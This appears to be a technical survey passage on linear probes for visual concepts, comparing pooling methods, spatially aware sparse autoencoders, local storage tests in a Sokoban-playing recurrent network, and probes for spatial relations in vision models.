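The averaged directions were learned from cleaner images with one shape each, so the table can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. But they also transferred well to photographs. Savietto and colleagues used directions for six colours, again learned from synthetic shapes, to make the models misreport the colour of real objects such as a red rose. The averaged directions succeeded in 84.7% of trials in Qwen, 88.4% in InternVL and 95.7% in Gemma. The attention-pooled directions succeeded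 in only 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7%, although they had detected the colours in new synthetic scenes with at least 99.6% accuracy.

For detection, the maximum or attention pooling is the better choice, at least for objects that fill few patches. For steering, a difference of averages is a safer starting point. An accurate probe's direction may not steer well, so it still needs to be tested. Goldberg and colleagues did not use their directions for steering, so we don't know whether those that detect well through the maximum would also steer well.

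### Neighbouring patches

Shuffling an image's patch tokens after the last layer would not change the score under any of the four formulas. Ten strong patches in one compact region count the same as ten scattered over the picture, although a real car is far more likely to produce the first pattern. Training on a mask doesn't help with this, because a per-location probe's loss is a sum over separate patches.

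Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied the same weakness in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It learns a large dictionary D of directions and rebuilds each token z_t as a combination a_t D, where the code a_t has only a few non-zero entries. A typical loss is

Σ_t ( ‖z_t − a_t D‖² + λ ‖a_t‖₁ )

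where ‖a_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, which keeps most entries at zero. Ideally, each direction in the dictionary stands for one concept. (With directions from a sparse autoencoder, Goldberg and colleagues found no advantage for the maximum. It scored 0.58 on COCO, the same as the mean.)

Rearranging the patches doesn't change this loss either. Mencattini and colleagues argue that it therefore doesn't favour one feature that covers a whole lawn over several features that each cover scattered parts of it. In DINOv2, they found that a patch's neighbours predicted its token better than the same number of random patches from the same image did, so a method that ignores the layout discards information.

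Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part u_t, which should resemble that of the neighbouring patches, and a local part r_t for edges and small objects. Besides the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, the loss contains

(μ/2) [ Σ w_tτ ( ‖u_t − u_τ‖² − ‖r_t − r_τ‖² ) + κ Σ_t ‖r_t‖² ]

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches t and τ, and w_tτ is the strength of their connection. A smooth feature with the values 1 and 1 on two neighbours adds nothing to the loss, while the values 2 and 0 give a squared difference of 4. For the local part, contrast between neighbours lowers the loss, and the term with κ stops this reduction from growing without limit. To compute the codes, the network first predicts the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours alone. The local part then encodes whatever the prediction missed.

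Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. Across four types of sparse autoencoder, Spatial-SAE recovered these directions better than the standard version in 96% of matched comparisons on average. They built the data from smooth regions and small local spots, which suits the method, although they avoided generating it from the method's own assumptions. The spatial terms added to the gain from splitting the code. With a well-chosen strength μ, these terms improved F1 for finding the active features by up to 6.9 percentage points over the same two-part network without them.

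The results on DINOv2's tokens for real photographs are more informative. For each labelled class, Mencattini and colleagues found the feature that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a supervised linear probe. In autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A second score, which rose from 15.5 to 25.9, measures how much more similar the codes are within a labelled region than across its border at the same distance. Both measures improved for all four types of autoencoder, but even the better features performed well below the supervised probe.

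Reconstruction was less accurate, however, especially for fine detail. The standard autoencoder's R² was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the grid and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. This hardly matters for grass or a ceiling, but it could matter for a concept that fills only one or two patches.

A supervised probe could use a simpler form of the same idea by averaging each patch's score with those of its eight neighbours before taking the maximum. A stray patch that scores 6 among zeros would drop to 0.67, while the centre of an object that scores 4 across a 3 × 3 block would stay at 4. The score of an object that fills only one patch would drop by the same factor as the stray patch's, so the averaging should depend on how large the concept usually is. Averaging also wouldn't help with concepts that are spatial relations, such as one object being above another.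 Mencattini and colleagues didn't test supervised probes.

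## How can one test whether a concept is stored where it appears?

One test is to train probes on windows of increasing size on the grid. A wider window should help a lot if the information about a square or an object lies in the surrounding cells, but a one-cell window should be nearly enough if it lies in the matching cell. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* on a network that plays a board game. Every square of the board has exactly one matching cell in the network and one correct label, whereas in photographs it is often unclear which cells should contain a concept.

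### A game on a grid

In Sokoban, the player walks around an 8 × 8 board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network receives the board as a grid with seven channels, which mark what each square holds, such as a wall, a box or an empty target.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent convolutional network. Each of its three layers has a cell state, a memory that it carries from one move to the next. The cell state has 32 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, and 3 × 3 filters update it three times per move. After 250 million training steps, the network solved 97.3% of new levels.

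Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the network plans ahead, although it wasn't built with a planning procedure. They guessed that a plan might consist of information attached to individual squares, and defined two concepts. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the player will next enter a square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept has five classes, the four directions and "never". The correct labels depend on what the network does later in the game, so they can't be copied directly from the board.

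Finding such concepts is a large part of the work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the results. The teams recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average, and did better on probing than on interventions. Four comparison systems recovered 6% to 19%. Their records suggest that they chose unsuitable probing targets early, which held back their later analyses.

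### Widening the window

For a window n cells wide, the probe's score for class k at square (x, y) is

l_k(x, y) = Σ_ij w_k,ij · g_(x+i, y+j)

where g is the cell state and the sum runs over the n × n cells centred on the square. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The weights are the same for every square, as in Net2Vec's probes. With 32 channels and five classes, a 1 × 1 probe has 160 weights and a 3 × 3 probe has 1,440. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on about 107,000 board positions from 3,000 games, with 64 labelled squares in each, so the probes had little opportunity to memorise their training data.

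Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicts "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, on which such a probe scores at most 0.2.

They also trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. The table shows the macro F1, calculated from their scores for each class, first for a 1 × 1 window and then for a 3 × 3 one.

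| Probe input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.94 |

The wider window raised the scores on the raw board by 0.24 and 0.27, but raised the scores on the activations by only 0.01 to 0.08. Windows of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 cells gave similar results. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores each concept at the matching cell.

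The raw-board control is needed because a probe might work out the answer by itself, for example by learning that the player tends to push a box onto an adjacent target. If the activations were only a copy of the board, a probe on them could do no better than the control. The control also shows that the surrounding squares are informative. Without it, a small gain from a wider window might only mean that those squares contain no useful information.

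However, the size of the gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that already scores 0.87 has little room to improve. For box push direction in layers 1 and 3, the 3 × 3 window closes about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score, compared with 36% on the raw board. By this measure, neighbouring cells help the probes on those layers at least as much as they help the raw-board control. The high scores of the 1 × 1 probes are better evidence, because the 32 numbers at a single cell give a score of at least 0.80, while nine squares of the raw board give at most 0.52.

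A probe can also gain some accuracy from neighbouring cells when the concept is stored locally. A plan is a connected path, so if the player will leave one square to the right, it will enter the next from the left. When a probe takes both cells as input, the signal in one can help correct an unclear signal in the other.

A high score from a 1 × 1 probe doesn't show that the information is *only* at the matching cell. During one move, nine rounds of 3 × 3 filters can carry information nine squares in every direction, which is further than the board is wide. The network also pools each layer's output over the whole board and feeds the result back to every cell. Any cell could therefore hold information about distant squares. One can test this by training a probe to predict a square's label from a cell three squares away. If storage is local, that probe should do much worse than one trained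 on the matching cell.

The result can also vary by layer. In a DRC with nine layers and one update per move, Bush and colleagues found clear local storage of approach direction only in layers 8 and 9, and of push direction only in layers 6 to 8. They also found signs of local storage in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, so local storage doesn't seem to depend on the DRC's recurrent memory.

### Writing to chosen squares

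To find out whether the network uses these notes, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added the probe's weight vector for class k to the cell state at one square:

g′_xy = g_xy + w_k

The researchers built 25 levels in which the player can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, then rotated and reflected each level to make eight versions. Without intervention, the network takes the short path. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short path at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the player had stepped on it. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long path. They tested the same idea on a second set of 200 levels, in which a box has a short and a long route.

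| Layer | Player's path | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones. Their success rates for the player's path varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked often. Disturbing the short path is sometimes enough to make the player leave it. The trained vectors worked much more reliably, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points.

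These results also suggest that the network uses the location of a "never" vector, because otherwise the vector would count against both paths equally. The random-vector control changes the vectors but not where they are added, so a stricter control would add the trained vectors to the wrong squares.

A probe can read a concept in a layer where changing that concept has little effect. In another set of levels, the network normally blocks a corridor with a box and then fails. Writing a better push direction at the box's square could make the network solve these levels. In layer 2, however, this worked no better than writing random vectors, even though the probes for push direction were most accurate there.

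Interventions were less successful on ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including a border of walls. They moved the activations just far enough for the probe's score to reach a chosen value, rather than adding a fixed vector. The box moved in the intended direction in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the player's direction, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

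In a later analysis of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain that the network's representations of the player's path affect the player's moves only when it isn't pushing a box. This may be why Bush and colleagues had so much more success with the player, since their levels made it walk to the boxes first. Another possible reason for failures is that the 2024 interventions edited only the current square, so the other squares still contained the old plan, which contradicted the edit.

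### Quantities that belong to no square

The value of a position, the network's own estimate of its future reward, is a property of the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted it with three kinds of linear probe. Probes on the full grid reached an R² of 0.977 to 0.997, depending on the layer, and probes on the channel averages reached 0.952 to 0.995. Probes that predicted the value from one square at a time reached only 0.41 to 0.79.

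Pooling probably works so well because it lets the probe count the squares on the player's planned path. Suppose a channel is 1 on each of the n squares that the player will still visit, and 0 elsewhere. Its average over 100 squares is n/100. The player loses 0.1 points per move, so if they visit each square once, the total penalty is 0.1n, or ten times the channel's average. A single cell holds only a 1 or a 0, so it can't provide the count. The single-square probes may have done as well as they did because the network itself feeds pooled information back to every cell.

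A probe on the full grid doesn't always find quantities that concern the whole board. Bush and colleagues trained probes with 10,240 weights to predict which move the network would make one to ten steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network apparently doesn't store its plan as an ordered list of moves, and a set of marked squares often doesn't determine which path the player will take first.

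A good 1 × 1 score can mislead, as the network's next move shows. In their later analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues found four channels that mark the next move at the player's square, one for each direction. Max pooling then copies this signal to every square of four other channels. Changing the first group of channels changed the move in 98.9% of cases, and changing the second changed it in 99.7%. A 1 × 1 probe could therefore read the next move from any corner of the board, but this wouldn't mean that the move is stored there. Approach and push directions are better suited to the window test because they vary between squares of the same board.

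The test also requires activations that lie on a grid. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes probes on a transformer that solves puzzles with digits on a 9 × 9 grid. The study used 729 linear probes, one for each digit in each cell. From the activations at a single token in layers 4 to 6, they identified without error which digits could still go in each cell. The puzzle's cells correspond to different directions in one vector, not to different places in the network, so the probes have no spatial window that could be widened.

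### One channel, sometimes one square off

In the Sokoban network, concepts can sometimes be found by inspecting the channels directly, without a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and classified 59 as "path channels". A typical path channel is active at the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, which lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square.

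To test this classification, they erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels.

Changing the channels directly also steered the network better than using the probe directions. Under the rule that counts any alternative direction, success rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the player. The gain for boxes is only slightly larger than the combined uncertainty of the two estimates, but the gain for the player is many times larger. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. If so, even a probe confined to the right square can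 mix the concept with other features, just as a "car" probe can mix cars with roads.

Many of the channels are shifted by a square or two, which also complicates the claim that the network stores a concept exactly where it appears. To measure the shifts, Taufeeque and colleagues moved a map of the board's contents and future moves by up to two squares along each axis, and chose the position that best predicted each channel. One channel for pushes to the right needed no shift, one for upward pushes was a square too high, and one for the player's upward moves was two squares too high and one too far left.

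A 1 × 1 probe that combines channels with different shifts mixes information about several squares, whereas a 3 × 3 probe can realign the channels. This might explain part of the improvement Bush and colleagues got from the wider window. However, their network may have smaller shifts than Taufeeque and colleagues' network, because it begins with 3 × 3 filters rather than 4 × 4 filters, which have no central cell.

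For the player's path, a shift of one square can also result from how the concept is defined. When the player leaves a square to the right, it enters the next one from the left, so the exit direction of one square is usually the approach direction of its neighbour. Bush and colleagues found that 1 × 1 probes predict approach direction moderately better than exit direction. Someone who probed only for exit direction might have concluded that the network stores the player's path less locally.

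### From a board to a photograph

The Sokoban results show that large, overlapping receptive fields don't rule out local storage. Each cell of the network can receive information from the whole board, just as each cell in the last layers of ResNet-50 can receive information from most or all of a photograph. The size of the receptive field limits what a cell could contain, but finding its actual contents requires a test.

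Training on Sokoban strongly favours storing information about a square at that square's position, because what happens on a square depends mainly on its neighbours and the network's final layers have separate weights for each position. An ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 averages its last feature map over all positions, so its training doesn't directly reward storing information about a car at the car's cell. Bush and colleagues describe local storage as an assumption that may hold for other convolutional game-playing networks but probably not for networks without a grid.

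Objects in photographs also cover several cells, which makes a gain from a wider window harder to interpret. Most neighbours of a car cell are car cells too, so a 3 × 3 probe can average out noise even if every cell stores its own part of the car. A single cell may also show too little of an object to identify it, as with the digits that Schwalbe and Schels probed. One could separate these effects from storage spread across cells by scoring the probes on objects that fit in one cell, and on cells just inside and outside an object's outline.

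The raw-input control needs a replacement as well. Sokoban's board comes with its contents already labelled, so a linear probe can make some use of them. A linear probe on pixels would recognise cars poorly at any window size, so a small gain from widening the window on the activations would no longer stand out. A fairer control would crop the photograph to the window, run the network on the crop alone, and train the probe on the resulting activations. If wider crops help a lot while wider windows on the full photograph's feature map help little, the matching cell already contains the relevant information from its surroundings. However, the crops would have to be enlarged or padded, and the network may handle such images less well.

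Local interventions are informative only in some layers. ResNet-50 averages its last feature map over all positions before computing class scores, so adding a "car" vector to one cell changes the scores equally whether that cell is on the car or in the sky. To test whether the network uses the concept's location, one has to intervene in an earlier layer, so that later filters can still respond to the changed cell's surroundings.

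## Which probe suits which kind of concept?

A probe should ignore whatever can change without changing the concept, and keep whatever the concept depends on. A car is still a car when it moves across the frame, so a probe for "car" can ignore position, but a probe for "car on the left" has to use it.

### Objects, parts and materials

For objects, sharing weights across positions loses little useful information and reduces the training data needed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend mask training for object-like concepts, and a combination of ordinary and mask training when the direction has to both predict the concept and locate it. Their results favour the combination, because the probe trained only with masks was much worse at detecting objects in ordinary photographs. Without masks, the pooled logistic probe is the natural choice, although it tends to respond to the object's usual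 surroundings too.

A probe for a part, such as "wheel", also has to ignore the rest of the object. If the negative images are random photographs, the probe can solve the task by detecting cars. Masks help because they label the bodywork as background, but a wheel's outline can vanish on a 7 × 7 grid, so a layer with a finer grid is better. The probe should classify the image by its highest-scoring cells, because averaging over the whole grid dilutes the score of a part that fills one cell. These cells are like the few strong patches that Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators. Testing the probe on photographs of cars with hidden wheels would show whether it has learned "wheel" or "car".

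Mask training biases probes toward textures. This bias made the "car" probe respond to shiny metal, but it helps when the concept is a material or texture, such as "metal". A probe for a material should respond to it regardless of the object. If all the wood in the training set belongs to tables and floors, the probe's direction may include their shapes, so the test images should show other wooden things, such as spoons and boats.

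### Scenes and properties of the whole image

The concept "kitchen" includes the sink, the cupboards and the tiles. Features that would be spurious for "kettle" are therefore legitimate evidence for "kitchen", and testing the probe on new backgrounds makes no sense. Average pooling suits scenes because it combines many weak clues from across the image, while max pooling might base the score on a single refrigerator. One can check for this dependence by painting out the objects one at a time. The score should fall a little each time rather than collapse when the refrigerator is removed.

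Greyscale is also a property of the whole image, but a photograph is greyscale only if no part of it has any colour. Suppose a channel is 1 in coloured cells and 0 elsewhere, and an otherwise grey photograph contains a red bus that fills 2 of 49 cells. The channel's average is 0.04, close to the 0 of a greyscale image, but its maximum is 1. A probe that takes each channel's maximum and gives this channel a negative weight would therefore work well. Scoring each cell for greyness and taking the highest score would work badly, because most colour photographs have a grey cell somewhere.

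Training data for such properties is easy to make. For example, one can convert every photograph to greyscale and use the two versions as a positive and a negative example. Both groups then show the same subjects, so the probe can't rely on differences in subject matter, such as hats being more common in old photographs.

### Left half, right half

Some concepts are tied to a particular part of the frame, such as the dark corners in photographs of skin lesions. A flattened probe can learn them, but it needs examples for every position. A compromise with fewer weights is to divide the grid into regions, average each channel within each region, and join the averages into one vector. With two regions, a probe on ResNet-50's last feature map has 4,096 weights instead of 100,352.

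*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) compared this region pooling with ordinary average pooling in six small vision-language models, which answer questions about images by passing the output of a vision transformer to a language model. The images were street scenes from a driving simulator, rendered in sets in which only one thing changed, such as whether a pedestrian was present, which of a truck's blinkers was on, or which way a bicycle faced. The context was the same for every answer, so a probe could not use it. Each class had 400 training images and 50 test images for each concept and distance.

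With average pooling, probes on the last layer of the vision transformer detected a pedestrian 5 metres away with 93–100% accuracy, depending on the model. They identified the active blinker with only 53–58% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Theodoridis and colleagues rescaled accuracy a by the accuracy c of guessing:

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if a is below c

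On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes for the blinker scored close to 0 throughout the vision transformer with average pooling. Region pooling raised the score to about 0.85 in the model Ovis2.5 and 0.73 in Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. Probes for which side of the road a pedestrian was walking on were nearly perfect at short distances with region pooling, but reached at most 0.76 with average pooling.

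The differences are large, but the two regions suit these questions unusually well. The truck is straight ahead, so its blinkers lie on opposite sides of the dividing line. The probe only has to detect which half contains the light or the pedestrian. The experiment therefore shows that the activations retain rough location, but it doesn't show that they encode a relation between two objects that could be anywhere.

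Orientation depends more on local features. A filter that responds to handlebars pointing left won't respond in the same way to their mirror image, so average pooling can preserve a bicycle's direction. In the last vision layer, average-pooled probes identified this direction with 70–86% accuracy at 5 metres, compared with 56–71% for a pedestrian's. Region pooling improved accuracy in several models, presumably because the front and back of the bicycle fell into different halves. It would help less with a bicycle that lies entirely in one half. At 20 metres or more, probes could barely read the bicycle's direction even with region pooling, so a probe that works on nearby objects may fail on distant ones.

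For orientations between left and right, a regression on the raw angles would treat 359° and 1° as far apart, even though they are almost the same. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) avoids this by training one linear regression to predict the sine of the angle and another to predict the cosine, both on flattened features.

### Two objects and one average

A probe for "A left of B" has to be sensitive to the order of A and B but not to where the pair is. Suppose a row of seven cells contains one A and one B. Channel a is 1 in A's cell and 0 elsewhere, and channel b does the same for B. Both features are purely local, meaning each cell's value depends only on what is in that cell.

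If A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 5, both channel averages are 1/7, and they stay 1/7 if the objects swap places. The pooled vector is the same in both cases, so no probe that reads it can tell them apart.

A flattened probe can distinguish the two cases. If it weights channel a by −x and channel b by x in cell x, its score is x_B − x_A, the signed distance from A to B. This is 3 in the first case and −3 after the swap. But learning these weights requires examples of each object in most cells.

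A channel p that is 1 in the first cell, 2 in the second and so on doesn't help the pooled probe by itself, because its average is the same in every image. The network has to combine position with content. For example, if channel a were x_A in A's cell instead of 1, and channel b were x_B in B's cell, their averages would be x_A/7 and x_B/7, and a linear probe could subtract one from the other.

Attention can also make the relation readable. The token at A can collect information from the token at B, and a later step can record in A's cell that B is to its right. This new feature is 1 in one cell for the first order and 0 everywhere for the second, so averaging doesn't remove the difference. A convolutional network can do the same once a receptive field covers both objects. Something similar may happen in the driving models. In the middle of the language model, the rescaled score for the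 blinker jumped from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 within one or two layers, even though the probes averaged the image tokens. But these probes also read the last token of the question, so the information may have been in that token instead.

If the network hasn't combined the objects, an attention-pooled probe can combine them. Suppose it gives each cell an attention score of 10(a + b) + p, which is high for both objects and increases slightly to the right. With A in cell 2 and B in cell 5, the scores are 12 and 15, and B gets 95% of the weight. If the objects swap places, A gets 95%. The probe can then read from the weighted average which object is further right.

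### Spatial relations in thirteen vision models

*SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested how much selective pooling helps with real networks. The researchers used a game engine to render near-photorealistic scenes of two objects and a person in five environments, such as a desert and a city. The probe had to say whether the second object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the first, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The direction was relative to the camera in one version of the task and relative to the person in the other. The second version requires the positions of the person and both objects. To avoid ambiguous answers, the researchers discarded scenes in which the direction was within 15 degrees of a diagonal.

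Three probes were compared on the patch tokens of each network's last layer. The first averaged all tokens (average pooling). The second learned one attention map, which gave each patch a weight before averaging. The third learned four attention maps, so it could weight the patches of several objects separately. The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five environments.

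| Network | Camera's view | Person's view |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Base | 60.5 → 88.1 → 93.2 | 48.1 → 67.0 → 69.7 |
| MAE | 59.9 → 84.9 → 92.6 | 42.6 → 64.5 → 70.7 |
| CLIP | 41.3 → 59.5 → 63.5 | 37.0 → 51.4 → 53.4 |
| DINOv2 with registers, Large | 69.7 → 86.5 → 95.2 | 51.7 → 66.9 → 74.9 |
| VGGT | 56.0 → 87.9 → 96.2 | 44.3 → 65.9 → 76.7 |

MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. VGGT started from the weights of the large DINOv2 in the table and then trained on camera positions, depth and the movement of points. This extra 3D training appears to have made the network worse at spatial relations when the probe uses average pooling, but better when it uses four attention maps. A poorly chosen probe can therefore reverse a comparison between networks.

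Average pooling does better than guessing, but this doesn't prove that the averages contain left–right order. A nearer object fills more patches, so a probe can use the averages to tell which object is in front. If it got every "front" and "behind" right this way and guessed between left and right, it would score 75%, more than any average-pooled probe in the table.

The camera's aim also makes the task easier. Kargin and colleagues pointed the camera at the centre of the group, so an object near the left edge of the frame probably has the others on its right. A probe could therefore often tell left from right by locating a single object. Shifting the camera's aim slightly at random would remove this clue.

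Each probe was trained and tested on the same three kinds of object in the same environment. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the cactus in the desert scenes with a barrel and used a different person. After adapting to 25 images of the new scenes, the original probes for the camera's view reached about 82%, matching new probes trained on 500. Part of what they had learned therefore carried over to other objects.

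CLIP's low scores may also depend on the layer. In *Sophon* (2026), linear probes for spatial direction reached about 85% on DINOv2 and SigLIP, matching the best result for CLIP. The information in those two networks was concentrated in the middle layers. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a low score in the last layer is weak evidence that a network doesn't encode a relation.

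### When the average is a sentence

CLIP also has a separate network for captions, which raises the same problem. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) built captions from annotated photographs and changed one word or phrase at a time, for example "on" to "beneath". They trained a linear probe to recognise the relation in the original captions, then tested whether it identified the new relation in the edited ones. The probe's input was the token at the end of the text, which summarises the whole caption. Their baseline was the same kind of probe trained on word counts alone.

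There were 16 relations, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. The probe on CLIP identified the new relation in about 13% of cases, compared with 43% for the word counts. For 12 colours, the probe and the word counts were nearly equal, at 40% and 42%.

The relation was mostly missing from CLIP's summary of the caption, not just stored there in a form that a linear probe can't decode. On one split of the data, replacing the linear probe with a network with two hidden layers raised accuracy only from 13% to 15%, far below the 42% that a linear probe got from word counts. The caption's tokens did contain the information, since a linear probe on the tokens of the relation word itself was 99% accurate.

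Part of the loss comes from encoding up to five sentences in one vector. When the caption contained only the edited sentence, accuracy rose to 55%, while word counts reached 100% because the edited word is the answer. But word counts can't distinguish "cat on mat" from "mat on cat", just as channel averages can't distinguish the two orders of A and B. On pairs like these, the CLIP probe reached 57.4%, against 50% for guessing, so the summary vector retains only a little information about order.

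These results concern captions. Garg and Shani didn't change the photographs or probe the image network, so their results can't show whether CLIP's patch tokens encode spatial relations.

### Does the probe read the relation or work it out?

In the seven-cell example, no cell contains the relation, but the attention-pooled probe is always right because it compares A and B itself. If a similar probe succeeds on a real network, the network may store only what is at each location, while the probe computes the relation.

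Kargin and colleagues respond by counting weights. On the Base networks, the probe with one attention map has 5,381 weights, only 769 more than the average-pooled probe, yet for DINOv2 it is 28 percentage points more accurate on the camera's view. The probe with four maps has 77,380 weights and gains only another 5 points. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But a probe needs only a few weights to compute the relation in the example, so a small probe can still be doing that computation itself.

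The random-label control tasks of *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* address a different problem, that a large probe may memorise its training data. For a relation, one could assign a random answer to each pair of positions. A probe that scores high on the real relation and low on the random one hasn't just memorised the layouts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used activations from a randomly initialised language model, so control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. One should therefore also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

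A probe that computes x_B − x_A itself would pass both of these controls. It would fail on random answers, because they don't follow from the positions in any simple way, and it might fail on an untrained network because it couldn't recognise the objects. To find where the comparison happens, one could test each layer with a probe too simple to compare the positions itself. If a linear probe on A's token alone can predict whether B is to the left or right of A, the network has already combined information about the two objects. Objects must appear everywhere in the frame for this test, since otherwise the probe could infer the answer from A's position alone.

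Another approach is to test the probe outside the range of its training data. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) studied the direction from which a camera views two objects. The camera moved while the centres of both objects stayed at the same pixels, so their positions in the image did not reveal the viewing angle. In eight pretrained models, the difference between the two objects' features followed the cosine and sine of that angle. Decoders that used measurements of visible shapes and shadows were as accurate as the probes within the training range, but failed at camera positions outside it. The probes stayed accurate there in seven of the eight models, which makes it less likely that they were only using the same shape and shadow measurements.

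The same study suggests a simple probe for relations in general. The user supplies the locations of both objects, subtracts object A's token from object B's, and trains a linear probe on the difference. If each token has a position channel, that channel of the difference is x_B − x_A. The probe doesn't have to search the image, so it can compute less by itself.

A network may compute a relation that has no effect on its output. At the last token of InternVL3.5, a linear probe identified the truck's active blinker with 99.9% accuracy, but the model's answers were right only half the time. In one image generator in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, editing the features that encoded the viewing angle changed the objects instead of the viewpoint. To test what a model's answers depend on, *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) replaces the tokens that cover an object with an average token, and as a control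 replaces the same number of randomly chosen tokens. If accuracy falls further when the object's tokens are replaced, the model's answers depend on those tokens.

### Matching probe and concept

The last column of the table shows whether researchers have tested each recommendation on that kind of concept or whether it follows only from how the probe works.

| Concept | Suitable probe | Data needed | Main risk | Check | Basis |
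|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object ("car") | Pooled, or Mixed if masks exist | Image labels; masks for Mixed | Usual surroundings | New backgrounds | Experiments |
| Small part ("wheel") | Mask-trained with shared weights; highest cell decides | Masks and a fine grid | Detects the whole object | Same object with the part hidden | Experiments for the maximum; otherwise reasoning |
| Material or texture ("wood") | Mask-trained with shared weights | Masks on varied objects | Shape of typical objects | Same material on unfamiliar objects | Reasoning |
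| Scene ("kitchen") | Average-pooled | Image labels | One telltale object | Paint out objects one by one | Reasoning |
| Greyscale | Max-pooled by channel | Each photograph with and without colour | Misses small coloured areas | Grey images with one coloured object | Reasoning |
| Place in the frame ("dark corners") | Flattened or region-pooled | Feature present in and outside the place | Habits of the photographer | Same feature elsewhere | Experiments |
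| Orientation ("facing left") | Region-pooled, or flattened for exact angles | Matched images at several distances | Object small or entirely in one region | Move the object | Experiments for left and right; reasoning for exact angles |
| Relation ("left of") | Several attention maps, or linear on the difference between two tokens | Thousands of varied layouts; object locations for the difference | Probe computes the relation | Untrained network, simpler probe, new positions | Experiments for the probes; mostly reasoning for the checks |
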